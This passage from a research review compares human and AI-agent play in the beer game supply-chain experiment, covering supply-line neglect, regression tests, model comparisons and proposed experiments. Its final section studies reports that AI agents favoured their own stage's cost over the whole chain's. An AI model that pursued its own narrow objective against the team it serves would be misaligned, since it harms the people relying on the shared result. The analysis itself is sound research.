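The mistake with the most consistent evidence is neglecting delayed deliveries. Players made it in every one of these experiments, whether or not demand was known and whether or not they could see each other's stock. Sterman also found it in an earlier game about capital investment in which each person played alone. A limit on attention may describe this mistake better than it explains it. If players just had too much to think about, giving them the right rule and removing the need to guess what their partners would do should have helped, but the share of the supply line they counted rose only from 0.08 to 0.10 and then 0.14, and neither increase is large enough to rule out chance. Croson and colleagues conclude that people have a deeper difficulty with systems in which effects arrive late.

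Distrust probably makes things worse. Orders were much steadier when everyone heard the best rule, although the announcement taught players how to play as well as reassuring them about the others. Distrust alone doesn't easily explain the experiment with automated partners. Those players knew that the programs would follow the best rule, yet 69% of them still ordered an amount other than four cases without provocation, almost the same proportion as before.

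Players may have reacted less strongly to a shortage when their partners were automated. The median player ordered 47% of the shortfall each week in the basic game and 24% with automated partners, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The researchers compare the milder reaction to a driver who keeps more distance from the next car and can ease off when it slows instead of braking hard. Reacting mildly does less damage when a player is also forgetting most of the goods on order.

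Some distrust is also reasonable. In *Results of a Beer Game Experiment*, Edali and Yasarcan simulated a stage whose partners managed their stock badly, and their results did not support using the textbook settings in that case. A player who departs from the best rule for a competent team may therefore be responding sensibly to their actual team.

Selfishness is the hardest explanation to defend, because experimenters usually pay for the team's result, as Sterman did with his pot. Wu and Katok split each team's earnings equally. Croson and Donohue paid every player $5 plus a bonus of up to $20, which rose as the team's total cost fell. A player who saved a dollar by costing a teammate two would have lost money. Some players may still have cared most about their own stage's record, and a team far behind in Sterman's game had little chance of winning the pot. But neglecting the supply line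 also hurts the player who does it, as in the twelve-week example, and people do it even when they have no human partners to exploit.

These payments also limit what we can learn about self-interest from the human results. The results show that teams with a shared objective can fail badly, but not how people would play if each earned a bonus for low costs at their own stage.

### Whether managers do better than students

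Most of these players were students, so a company might expect its own planners to do better. The direct evidence is thin. Croson and Donohue ran the known-demand game with 20 members of a professional association of logistics managers. They discarded one team of four because its distributor and manufacturer had colluded. (It was also the worst-performing team.)

Orders in the remaining four teams were steadier than the students'. From retailer to wholesaler, for example, the average variance rose by 14%, compared with 73% among students. The variance still increased at 75% of the links, and 15 of the 16 professionals neglected the supply line, to about the same degree as the students. Many of them already knew the beer game, and nobody paid them, so their steadier orders may have had little to do with experience at work. Sterman's group included both students and executives, but he did not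 report their results separately, so his results don't show whether such experience matters either.

Croson and colleagues see no evidence of systematic differences between students and professionals in this game. They also doubt that experience alone would solve the problem, since a manager who has experienced unstable orders may conclude that suppliers are unreliable and start building reserves sooner.

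Student teams are therefore a usable stand-in for managers who decide orders by hand. But many firms can get automated ordering with their stock-tracking software, and these systems can count every case on order. For a company that already uses such a system, the relevant comparison for an AI agent is the system's fixed rule.

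## Running the beer game with AI agents

The first researchers to put language models into the beer game mostly wanted to see whether the models could play it at all. In *InvAgent* (2024), Yinzhu Quan and Zefang Liu built a four-stage supply chain run by language models. *SupplyNet* (2026), which extends their chain to a network of companies, credits them with showing that the approach was feasible. Also in 2024, Samuel Kirshner repeated Croson and Donohue's experiment with GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues report that, in his experiment, letting GPT-4 see the other stages' stock made no significant difference to the variance of its orders (p = 0.573). They also complain that many studies with language models repeated their experiments too few times to support a statistical test.

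### Setting up the game

The program that runs the game is simple. The harder part is keeping everything except the players the same, so that any difference in cost comes from them.

Joo and colleagues drew ten series of daily purchases in advance and used the same ten for every model and for the fixed rules they compared the models with, so that no model would have lower costs just because its customers' purchases were steadier. They chose the targets for their order-up-to policy using 400 other series. They also put the same model at all four stages, so a difference between two chains reflected the models rather than which model was at which stage.

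The length of the game matters because mistakes take a long time to show up. Sterman's teams had their worst backlogs in weeks 20 to 25 and their largest surpluses after that, so a test that stops at week 20 can miss much of the damage. Joo and colleagues, like Sterman, overstated the length of the game to the players. They told the agents that the business would run for about 60 days but stopped after 40.

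A tester should decide before the first game how to treat faulty replies. In 11 of 6,640 replies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave one order and then a second that was 1 to 3 units lower. Joo and colleagues always used the first, a choice that hardly matters when such replies are so rare. But Long and colleagues found that two models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Discarding games with invalid orders would make a model look better than it is. Replacing each invalid order with zero would create shortages that the model's orders did not cause.

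The results should include the model's exact version and settings, such as how much reasoning it may do before it answers.

### Weaker and stronger models

Jiang and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for human subjects by copying the human experiments with random demand, in which customers buy between 0 and 8 cases a period. They used the usual starting stock, delays and charges. Each game lasted 20 periods, and they ran each setting 32 times.

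The experiments used two weaker models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. In a uniform team, one model runs all four stages. Other teams had a single stronger member, or members who could see each other's stock. The instructions asked every model, including the weaker two, to write out its reasoning before ordering. The effect of using a reasoning model is easier to isolate by comparing V3 with R1, because they share much of their design, whereas GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may differ in many other ways.

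The table gives the results for uniform teams without shared information, next to those of the two student groups that played the same game in the 2023 replication.

| Players at all four stages | Total chain cost | Median order variance | Mean order variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 18.7 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 12.3 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 23.1 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 13.9 | 31.4 |
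| Students, Dallas | – | 20.5 | 8,434 |
| Students, Madison | – | 30.9 | 1,148 |

The reasoning model cost 35% less than the weaker model in the DeepSeek pair and 12% less in the GPT pair.

All four teams produced a bullwhip effect. Jiang and colleagues checked this with a sign test, which counts how often the variance of orders rises from one stage to the next and how often it falls. Each team had 96 comparisons, from three links in each of 32 games, and variance rose far more often than chance would explain (p < 0.001). They report variance increases of 82% for DeepSeek-V3, 80% for DeepSeek-R1 and 74% for both GPT teams. These percentages are probably the share of links at which variance rose, not the size of the rise, because 79 of 96 links is 82.3%. If so, DeepSeek-V3 amplified orders about as often as Croson and Donohue's students, who did so at 82% of links.

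Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agents' orders varied much less than people's. A few students who placed huge orders account for most of the very large gap in mean variance. The weaker models' median variances fall within the human range, from 17.3 in the original Minnesota experiment to 30.9 in Madison. Only the reasoning models' medians are below those of all three groups of students. The reasoning models' orders still typically varied about twice as much as customers' purchases, which have a variance of about 6.7.

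People and AI agents differed most at the extremes. The standard deviation of order variance was 27,620 among the Dallas students and 90 for GPT-4.1, the most erratic of the four models. A company that worries mainly about a planner ordering 30,000 cases by mistake might care more about this difference than about the medians.

Some of the remaining amplification may be excusable. Jiang and colleagues treat demand as known, but the messages to agents printed in their paper omit the fact that purchases range evenly from 0 to 8, so the agents may have had to infer this from past orders.

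Having to learn about demand only partly explains the agents' bullwhip effect. The researchers also tested a simple rule that estimates demand from a moving average of recent sales and counts incoming shipments. It had to learn about demand in the same way, but it produced no significant bullwhip effect (p = 0.37). Their regression on the agents' orders also points to supply-line neglect. However, two programs that learned the game by trial and error amplified orders too, so the problem is not limited to language models.

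Jiang and colleagues wanted a substitute for human subjects, who are not steady, so they count the simple rule's steadiness against it. A company choosing software to place its orders would see that steadiness as an advantage. The paper's cost table covers only the AI teams, so it does not show how much money the rule would have saved.

### Teams that cost less than students

Long and colleagues asked whether companies could use AI agents to run a supply chain, and compared the agents with the Georgia Tech student teams. In their main comparison, each model played 30 games of 25 weeks. The results below are for default agents, which had no shared data and no spending cap.

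| Model at all four stages | Average total chain cost | Compared with student teams |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 22,000 | about 3.8 times as much |
| GPT-4o mini | about 13,000 | about 2.2 times as much |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | about 31% less |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 33% less |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 73% to 77% less |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages in the study. GPT-5 mini's costs in the game were 70% lower than GPT-4o mini's, and Llama 4 Maverick's were 82% lower than Llama 3.3's. The calculated figures are rough because the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. Long and colleagues report that Qwen-3 4B's costs were 77% below the students', but its average cost of 1,585 is 73% below. They also say that many earlier models had costs ten times as high as people's, so the two older models in the table were probably not the worst.

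Size doesn't explain why the newer models did better. Qwen-3 4B has about 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while Llama 3.3 has 70 billion. Long and colleagues think the ability to reason through a problem in steps matters most. Their evidence fits this but doesn't prove it, because model generations differ in many other ways too. The two DeepSeek models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment provide better evidence, with a saving of 35%.

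When given extra data, a spending cap and better instructions, the three newer models ran up costs 50% to 80% lower than the students did. These figures are averages, and single games could turn out much worse.

The students may have been an easy benchmark, and an agent that beat them by a third might well lose to another group. If GPT-5 mini's 3,927 was 33% below the students' average, they paid about 5,900 in 25 weeks, whereas Sterman's teams paid $2,028 in about 36 weeks. Differences in the rules or the charges may explain part of this gap.

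### Why the two studies sound so different

Jiang and colleagues stress how poorly AI agents coordinate, while Long and colleagues stress how far they can outperform people. Their findings differ less, since both groups saw a bullwhip effect and found that more advanced models incurred lower costs in the game.

The two studies reach different results partly because they use different measures. Jiang and colleagues use a sign test, which counts a link the same whether the variance of orders rises by 1% or tenfold. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both scored 74% on this test, so it shows no improvement, although GPT-5's team had 12% lower costs and 40% lower median order variance. Long and colleagues judge agents mainly by average cost, which reflects improvements of this kind.

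The agents in the two studies also had to meet different standards. Jiang and colleagues hypothesised that no bullwhip effect should occur when demand is known and steady, so they counted any consistent amplification as a failure. Long and colleagues' agents only had to incur lower costs than student teams, which also amplify orders.

The pattern of demand also matters. In Long and colleagues' game, demand rises once and stays up, so an agent that responds to larger orders is at least partly right. The same response wastes money in Jiang and colleagues' game, where demand only fluctuates at random.

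DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest costs of any single-model team in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, but a later version, DeepSeek-R1-0528, was one of the two models that kept breaking the ordering rules in Long and colleagues' study. The difference could be due to the model version, the wording of the instructions or the required answer format. A company therefore can't assume that a model that did well in one published test will do well in its own system.

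A smaller test shows how much the choice of human benchmark matters. In June 2026 the software company Happily published *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, an account of one session with four AI teams and two human teams. Customer demand followed the same pattern as in Sterman's game. After 32 weeks the AI teams' costs averaged $4,709, 2.6 times the human teams' average of $1,814. The largest weekly order averaged 59 cases for AI factories and 18 for human ones.

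But Happily charged twice the usual rates. At Sterman's rates, its human teams would have paid about $900, less than half what his teams paid, although their game was slightly shorter and some of them had played before. The AI teams would have averaged about $2,900 over 36 weeks, roughly 44% more than Sterman's teams. That is still a poor result, but much of the headline gap between AI and human teams comes from two unusually good human teams.

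The agents that placed the orders ran on a smaller, faster model that Happily doesn't name. They used a simple prompt and kept no memory of their strategy from week to week. Claude Opus 4.8 designed and ran the experiment but did not play, so the result doesn't show how well it would have ordered. The agents at the four stages saw only their own stock, orders and deliveries, although Happily argues that the AI had more context than the people because Opus 4.8 had read the game's source code. Happily sells a product for improving coordination between people and advertises it at the end of the article.

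### Results for newer models

Jiang et al. and Long et al. ran their experiments on models from 2025 or earlier. There is less evidence on models from late 2026.

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) begins with a supply chain in which AI agents run small businesses and are told to make money. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, and the researchers link the losses to ordinary coordination failures between the agents. They ran their experiments with the models available when they submitted the paper, and again in December 2026 with 16 newer models, two of which had been modified so that they no longer refuse requests.

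Bankruptcies are hard to compare with the beer game's results because they depend on prices and starting cash, which the beer game lacks. One company can also go bankrupt while its suppliers and customers do well, so a count of bankruptcies does not measure what the whole chain lost. It would help to know how often people go bankrupt under the same rules. Amar, whose game also gives each company limited cash, plans to have student teams play it and to test frontier models.

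The most useful figures for recent models come from Joo and colleagues. Their experiment is mainly about typhoon warnings, but in some games no warning arrives and the port stays open, so these are effectively ordinary beer games. Demand, delays, starting stock and costs match those used by Jiang and colleagues. The agents can see the demand distribution and their supply line.

| Players at all four stages | Total chain cost over 40 days | Compared with the order-up-to policy |
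|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to policy | 593 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 4% more |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 16% more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 44% more |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 77% more |
| Rule imitating Sterman's average player | 1,284 | 116% more |

All four models did better than the human-like rule, and none did better than the order-up-to policy. The human-like rule stands in for people but may perform better than they do. Its factory orders had 3.8 times the variance of customer demand, compared with about 8 times for Croson and Donohue's students, who faced the same kind of demand. Real teams would probably have had costs above 1,284.

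Each model played only ten games without a warning, so the difference between 4% and 16% may be due to chance. The researchers also set the models' reasoning effort to low, and more reasoning might have changed the ranking. However, these results show no simple link between the amount of reasoning and the cost. Even at low effort, Opus 5.5 and Terra reasoned before most replies, with Opus 5.5 reasoning at greater length. Sol usually answered straight away, yet its chain cost less than Opus 5.5's.

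Terra's cost of about 15 a day is more than a third lower than DeepSeek-R1's 24 per period, but this gap is not a reliable measure of how much newer models have improved, because the two games differed. Joo and colleagues' game lasts twice as long. The starting stock costs 24 a day until the agents run it down, and those early days raise the average more in a game of 20 periods. Joo and colleagues' agents also had clearer instructions. A fair test would run the old and new models in the same game.

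Joo and colleagues attribute the higher costs of the two Claude chains mainly to the amount of stock they held. Always holding too much stock and supply-line neglect are different mistakes that can lead to the same total cost. To tell which one an agent is making, a tester has to look at how its individual orders respond to goods already on the way.

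## Testing for short-sightedness

An agent that aims to keep a large stock will order less when a large delivery is on its way, while an agent that doesn't account for what it has already ordered will keep ordering as before. A test for short-sightedness therefore has to measure how much an agent's new orders fall as the amount already on order grows.

### The supply-line regression

A regression is a statistical method that estimates how much an outcome changes when one quantity changes and the others stay the same. Jiang and colleagues fitted this one to their agents' orders:

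$$O_t=a_0+a_I I_{t-1}+a_R R_t+a_S S_t+a_N N_t+a_t t+\varepsilon_t$$

| Symbol (not the same letters as in Sterman's rule) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $O_t$ | The agent's order in period $t$ |
| $I_{t-1}$ | Stock minus backlog at the end of the previous period |
| $R_t$ | The order that arrives from the stage below |
| $S_t$ | The shipment that arrives from the stage above |
| $N_t$ | Outstanding orders, i.e. the supply line |
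| $t$ | The number of the period, in case orders drift up or down over time |
| $\varepsilon_t$ | The part of the order that the other terms don't explain |

The weights to compare are $a_I$, for stock, and $a_N$, for outstanding orders. Suppose an agent follows an order-up-to policy with a target of 20 cases. It ended yesterday with 6 cases, received 4 and shipped 5, so it has 5 on the shelf. Another 9 are on the way, so it orders 6. With one more case either on the shelf or on the way, it would have ordered 5, so both weights are −1. An agent that orders only a quarter of any shortfall at a time would have −0.25 for both. It reacts more slowly but still gives outstanding orders the same weight as stock.

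A case on the shelf and a case still on a lorry should get equal weight in this decision because of the delivery delay. Today's order will arrive in about four weeks, and by then everything already on order will have arrived too.

Now suppose that $a_I$ is −0.25 and $a_N$ is −0.05. An extra case on the shelf lowers the order by a quarter of a case, but an extra case on the way lowers it by only a twentieth. The agent therefore counts only a fifth of its supply line. This fraction, $a_N/a_I$, corresponds to $\beta$ in Sterman's rule. Because both weights are normally negative, an agent that neglects its supply line has $a_N > a_I$.

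### Neglect in every setting

Jiang and colleagues tested six kinds of team: one with all weaker models, one with all reasoning models, and four with a single reasoning model, placed at a different stage in each. They tested each kind with DeepSeek and GPT models, with and without shared stock data, for 24 settings in total. In all 24, agents gave outstanding orders less weight than stock (p < 0.001), and the reasoning models did so as consistently as the weaker ones.

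This is good evidence that the pattern exists, but not that it is large. The p-values come from a sign test, which uses only the number of agents with $a_N > a_I$. Each setting had 128 agents, four in each of 32 games, and a majority of about 83 to 45 would be enough for p < 0.001. An agent that counted 95% of its supply line would add as much to that majority as one that counted 5%. The paper doesn't report the sizes of the weights, so they can't be compared with those of Croson and Donohue's players, who counted about an eighth of their supply line. Its description of the agents' short-sightedness as "human-like" is therefore not fully supported.

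The missing sizes also weaken an explanation that Jiang and colleagues base on this result. When they put one reasoning model at any of the upper three stages, orders became more variable than in a team of weaker models. They argue that the stronger model was still short-sighted and used its better reasoning to overreact. But agents neglected the supply line in every setting, including the teams of four reasoning models, which had the lowest costs. Neglect could explain why some teams did worse only if those teams neglected the supply line more, and a sign test can't show whether they did.

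They also write that sharing information corrects short-sightedness. Orders did become steadier, but agents still neglected the supply line in all 12 settings with shared data, so sharing may only have reduced the neglect. The shared data included part of the supply line of every agent below the factory, because a supplier's backlog consists of orders it has yet to fill for the stage below. Croson and Donohue found that most people also kept neglecting the supply line when they could see everyone's stock.

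### Other reasons for unequal weights

The agents may not have seen all of their outstanding orders. Jiang and colleagues' instructions list "arriving deliveries" among the things an agent knows. In *InvAgent*, whose messages have very similar wording, each agent sees its arriving deliveries and the amount its supplier still owes it. Those two figures cover everything on order, because an order in that game reaches the supplier at once. In Jiang and colleagues' game, an order takes two periods to get there. If the agents saw only deliveries, they had no figure for their latest orders, and an agent without memory would have left them out through ignorance. Shared data would not have filled this gap, because an order that has yet to reach the supplier is not in the supplier's backlog either. (*InvAgent* is no better as a test of neglect, since its instructions include a "golden rule" for how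 large open orders should be.)

An agent that tends to repeat its previous order can also appear to neglect its outstanding orders. The previous order is now part of the supply line, so large supply lines and large new orders go together, and the estimated weight on outstanding orders rises towards zero. Joo and colleagues therefore added the agent's previous order to their regression. Its estimated effect was positive for all four models at all four stages, which indicates that the AI agents did tend to repeat their orders. Jiang and colleagues' regression lacks this term, so it may overstate the neglect.

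Amar's agents seemed to keep track of goods on the way, giving reasons such as "current stock and incoming shipments should cover demand". But they ordered in occasional large batches, so their orders swung widely, and an observer who looked only at the swings could have concluded that the agents were neglecting incoming goods.

Distrust of the supplier is only a partial excuse for ignoring outstanding orders, because a supplier in the beer game fills old orders before new ones, so today's order can't arrive ahead of them. Still, simulations by Edali and Yasarcan suggest that the textbook rule is not always best for a player with poor partners. A tester can avoid this question by letting programs run the other stages. In the beer game in *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business tests for language models, an AI agent plays the retailer and fixed formulas run the wholesaler, distributor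 and factory. Customer demand there jumps from 100 to 400 units in week 2, which is likely to leave even sensible suppliers short. Steadier demand would better test how the agent treats its supply line. As a human comparison, Croson and colleagues' players counted 14% of the supply line when they had automated partners.

Jiang and colleagues ran the same regression on three players that are not language models. One was their simple moving-average rule, which counts goods on order by design. It showed no neglect (p = 0.99), which means the game does not produce unequal weights by itself.

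The other two were the programs that had learned the game by trial and error. In IPPO, each stage learned separately, while in MAPPO the stages could draw on information about the whole chain during training. Both gave outstanding orders too little weight (p < 0.001 for IPPO and p = 0.021 for MAPPO). Neither was trained on human writing, so copying people can't be the only way to acquire the pattern. The programs may have learned the game imperfectly, or they may have learned to order smoothly, which can look like neglect of outstanding orders in the regression.

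### How much of the supply line current models count

Joo and colleagues' experiment avoids several of these problems. Their message gives everything "ordered, not yet received" as a single number, their regression allows for habit, and they report the size of each weight. They ran the regression on all their games, including those with typhoon warnings, and added terms for the warning and the port closure.

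| Player | Share of a stock shortfall ordered at a time | Share of supply line counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 13–28% | 69–90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18–25% | 52–84% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 14–25% | 47–80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6–8% | 27% at most |
| Sterman's average player | 26% | 34% |

The ranges cover the four stages. Three of the four models counted more of the supply line than Sterman's average player at every stage, although none counted all of it. Sonnet 5.5 did about as badly as people. It counted 27% of the supply line as importer (the distributor's place in this chain) and 13% as wholesaler. As retailer and factory, it ordered slightly more when more goods were on the way. So supply-line neglect varies widely between language models, even between two from the same company.

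Neglecting the supply line does not always produce a bullwhip effect. In games without a typhoon, the average variance of orders was lower than that of customer demand at every stage for all four models. Sonnet's orders stayed steady because it reacted weakly to shortages. Suppose a stage has 10 cases fewer than usual on the shelf and 10 more than usual on the way, so it needs nothing extra. A stage using Sonnet's weights as importer would order about 0.4 cases too many. Sterman's average player would order about 1.7 too many, despite counting slightly more of the supply line. A tester needs both columns of the table to judge how much damage neglect will do.

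In the typhoon games, the Sonnet importer ordered 2.2 units a day more while the port was closed than its stock and the other terms would predict, although nothing it ordered could arrive until the port reopened. The Sol and Opus importers ordered less. Receiving a warning raised the Sonnet chain's expected cost by 169 per game, compared with 17 to 62 for the other three. Sonnet also took the least account of its supply line, but with only four models this could be a coincidence.

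### Changing one number in the message

A regression is limited to the situations that come up in a game, but AI agents allow a more direct test. An agent without memory gets all its information about the game from its message, so a tester can write two messages that differ only in the number of goods on order and compare the replies.

For example, a tester could tell an agent that it has 6 cases in stock and 9 on order, ask 50 times how many more it wants to order, and average the answers. The tester then repeats this with 6 in stock and 17 on order, and again with 14 in stock and 9 on order. If the 8 extra cases on order lower the average order by 1 and the 8 extra in stock lower it by 4, the agent gives cases on order a quarter of the weight it gives cases in stock. The tester has to ask many times because, as Long and colleagues point out, agents' decisions vary even when demand and the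 state of the game are fixed. If the message includes a record of past orders, that record also has to match the new numbers.

Joo and colleagues used the same principle to measure reactions to the typhoon warning. Their program reused an agent's recorded answers as long as the messages it received stayed identical. On the day of the first warning, the games with and without it therefore had the same stock, orders and history, and differed only in the warning. Nobody can do this with human players, because they would remember the previous version of the question.

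### Short-sightedness in other tasks

Tasks without a supply chain help to show which part of the beer game gives agents trouble. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on several stock-control problems, including one with no delayed effects. In this newsvendor problem, the agent decides how many papers to buy for the day, and any left over are worthless. One day's purchase doesn't affect the next, so the agent's mistakes can't come from neglecting the future.

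People in this position tend to order too close to average demand, even when a high profit margin justifies ordering more. Zhao and colleagues measured this with an anchoring factor, which is 0 for the best order and 1 for average demand. If average demand is 100 and the best order is 140, an agent with a factor of 1 orders 100. GPT-4o scored close to 1. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.4, which would mean ordering 124. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.4, which would mean ordering about 85, even further from the best order than average demand is. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not show this bias.

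In the beer game, however, Gemini had the largest bullwhip effect of the five. It could solve a stock problem without delays or partners but not one with both. The delays may be the difficulty, but the partners could also explain the result. Zhao and colleagues attribute the models' bullwhip effect to overestimating demand. They didn't measure how much weight the models gave to goods in transit, so their results can't separate that explanation from supply-line neglect.

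A different kind of short-sightedness appears when an agent has to give up some reward now to learn something useful for later. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a row of buttons with unknown average payouts and 50 presses to earn as much as possible. A good player tries every button before settling on one. With 10 buttons, the larger models tried an average of 6.5 and then mostly kept pressing the best they had found. With 20 buttons, they tried an average of 9.

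The models' reasoning was often better than their choices. The researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to work through a standard formula that says which button to press next. It identified the right button 87% of the time. When its working was correct, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the best button it had already tried. Agents' explanations are therefore weak evidence about supply-line neglect, because an agent may write "9 cases are on the way" and still order as if they weren't.

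The experiment used small models from 2024, and the buttons gave rewards immediately, so it provides little evidence about delays. It does show that a model can favour the immediate reward even when it has worked out that something else is better.

### When choosing the best next step goes wrong

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, give a mathematical argument for why this can be disastrous. Their agent gives each possible action a score $\hat u(s,a)$ in its current situation $s$ and always takes the highest-scoring action. If it prefers action $a$ to action $b$ in some situation, then for any number $M$, however large, there is a task of at least two steps in which the agent earns 0 and the best possible plan earns at least $M$.

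To see why, suppose $a$ leads to a dead end with no rewards, and $b$ leads to a reward of $M$ one step later. The agent takes $a$ because its score is higher, and misses the reward. Since $M$ can be any number, there is no limit to how much the agent can lose. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising paths open, doesn't help in the worst case, because there can always be enough bad paths with higher scores to push out the good one.

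The proof is correct but proves less about real agents than it may seem to. It holds for any fixed scoring method, good or bad, because the task is designed afterwards to make that method fail. The order-up-to policy also chooses each order from the current figures without simulating the future, and it does very well in the beer game. Its "score" works because the supply line already contains the relevant information about the next few weeks. Acting one step at a time is harmful only when the score leaves out delayed effects, and whether a language model's score leaves them out is an empirical question.

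Wang and colleagues tested for short-sightedness by having models answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. Some first moves were traps that looked promising but led away from the answer. Models fell for 56% of the traps when they chose one step at a time, and 24% when they also looked a few steps ahead. They fell for 18% with FLARE, the researchers' own method, which simulates possible futures and plans again after every move. The methods did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap, so early mistakes caused most of the difference between the methods. Mistakes are easier to correct in the beer game, where a player who orders too much can order less the next week.

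The main tests used older models, such as LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o. In a separate test on sequences of practical tasks, a model that had learned by trial and error and reasoned before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, against 77.8% with FLARE. Training may therefore achieve much of what explicit planning does. An agent also has to look far enough ahead. Wang and colleagues prove that one step is enough in some tasks, but a beer game player who looked only one week ahead would never see an order arrive.

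### Possible causes and how to separate them

Language models learn from text written by people, who neglect delayed effects, so the models may have copied the habit. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar cause for anchoring, with a model matching patterns in text instead of working out the answer. Schmied and colleagues found a clear case of copying in the smallest Gemma model, which kept repeating whichever action appeared most often in its message, even if its reward was low. The largest model mostly didn't do this but still settled on a button too early. Imitation is also hard to reconcile with the behaviour of IPPO and MAPPO, which never saw human text, and it doesn't explain why Terra counts at least twice as much of its supply line as Sterman's average player.

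Another possibility is that models train mostly on tasks that end soon after they act, so they get little practice with costs that arrive weeks later. Training on the task itself helps. Schmied and colleagues rewarded the smallest Gemma model for its results, and the share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. When they added a bonus for trying new buttons, that share rose from about 50% to 70%. But better results after practice don't prove that a lack of practice caused the problem. IPPO and MAPPO neglected the supply line even after training on the beer game.

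A model may also not understand how delays work. For example, it reads that 9 cases are on order but doesn't work out what its stock will be once they arrive. Gemini's results and the benefit of looking ahead both fit this explanation. It may overlap with the previous one, since a model that has only done short tasks has had little chance to learn this.

Published studies of commercial models can't settle the question, because the companies disclose too little about their training, as both Jiang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. An experiment with an open model could. It would use programmed partners, known demand and the paired messages described above, and would measure how the share of the supply line that the model counts responds to three changes:

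| Change | If the model copies people | If it has trained only on short tasks | If it has no working picture of delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the same game as an unfamiliar task with no shops, stock or orders | Neglect shrinks | No change | No change |
| Add a correct forecast of stock for each of the next six weeks | Little change | Little change | Neglect largely disappears |
| First train the model on a different task with delays, rewarding the result of the whole run | Little change | Neglect shrinks | Neglect shrinks only if the model also gets better at forecasting its stock |

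For the last row, a second copy of the model should get the same amount of training but be rewarded only for immediate results. Otherwise, any improvement might come from extra practice of any kind. Before any of these, it is worth trying a simpler change proposed by Joo and colleagues, which gives the agent a single number for its stock plus its supply line, minus any backlog. If the neglect disappears, the agent may only have been failing to add two figures it already had.

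## Testing for self-interest

Jiang and colleagues tested beer game teams made up of one reasoning model and three weaker ones. Without shared data, a reasoning model working as wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered its own stage's cost but raised the chain's total cost above that of a team of four weaker models (751 for DeepSeek and 642 for GPT).

Jiang and colleagues plot the mixed teams' costs in a chart and describe only their direction in words. They report no statistical test of the increase, so it is unclear how easily chance could have produced it.

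The retailer was an exception. Using a reasoning model there made orders somewhat steadier, at every stage in the DeepSeek team and mainly at the factory in the GPT team. This is probably because the retailer sees what customers buy, while the other stages have to infer it from orders. A better retailer makes demand easier for all three of them to infer, whereas a better wholesaler still has to interpret a weak retailer's orders, and a weak distributor then has to interpret the wholesaler's.

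Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents without shared data behave "in a strongly self-interested manner". The costs fit that explanation but don't show why the agents acted as they did. The same was true for the supplier that got rid of its buffer.

### Harm without a selfish motive

Suppose a wholesaler that normally orders 8 cases a week is 12 cases short. A weak player orders the missing cases a few at a time. A stronger player orders 20 at once, the usual 8 plus the missing 12, which ends its shortage sooner and lowers its own cost. The distributor sees the order for 20 and doesn't know that next week's will be for 8 again. If it takes 20 as the new level of demand, it orders far too much from the factory, and both stages pay for the surplus. The wholesaler could have placed the same order while trying to keep everyone's costs down.

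This can't explain the result at the factory, which has no supplier to mislead. A factory can raise other stages' costs only by shipping late. Perhaps the stronger factory kept less spare beer, which saved it money while the stages below ran short. That is closer to self-interest, but a factory without shared data sees only what it owes the distributor, not what the shortage costs the wholesaler and the retailer.

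### What the messages asked for

Each week, every agent received a message telling it to "minimize the cost" and listing the charges for stock and backlog. The message did not specify whose cost. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang and colleagues define the goal as minimizing each stage's own cost, so an agent that read the message this way was simply following instructions.

The messages also told agents without shared data to decide "solely" on the basis of their own situation. Taken literally, this limits the information they may use, but a model could easily read it as permission to ignore its partners. Agents with shared data were instead asked for "globally optimal decisions", although Jiang and colleagues write that access to information is the only thing they varied in the text.

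This is a problem for their other main finding, that the selfish pattern disappeared when agents could see each other's stock. They argue that sharing this data aligned the agents' incentives with the chain's, but it did not change who paid for what. A selfish agent that could see the whole chain would still favour its own stage, and would have better data for doing so. If the pattern did disappear, either the agents had previously lacked information or they were following the new request, and neither would show that they preferred their own stage.

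### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A tester could vary the information and the instruction independently, which takes four versions of the message. Each letter below stands for the total chain cost under one version.

| | "Minimise your own stage's cost" | "Minimise the total cost of all four stages" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees only its own stage | A | B |
| The agent sees every stage's stock and backlog | C | D |

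The difference between B and D measures how much missing information adds to the chain's cost, because agents in both groups aim to minimise that cost. The difference between C and D measures the effect of the instruction on agents that can see the harm they do. The comparison in Jiang and colleagues is closest to A against D, which combines both effects. For example, if A is 700 and D is 600, information accounts for the whole saving when B is 700 and C is 600, but the instruction accounts for it when B is 600 and C is 700.

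These four versions show how agents respond to a goal, but not what they do without one. To find that out, the tester needs a fifth message that shows all the data and lists the charges but gives no goal. If the result is close to C, the agent behaves by default as if only its own costs mattered.

Published beer game studies already cover parts of this design. Joo and colleagues, for example, told their agents to minimise the whole chain's cost. But the studies used different models and rules, so comparing costs across them would not isolate the effect of the instruction.

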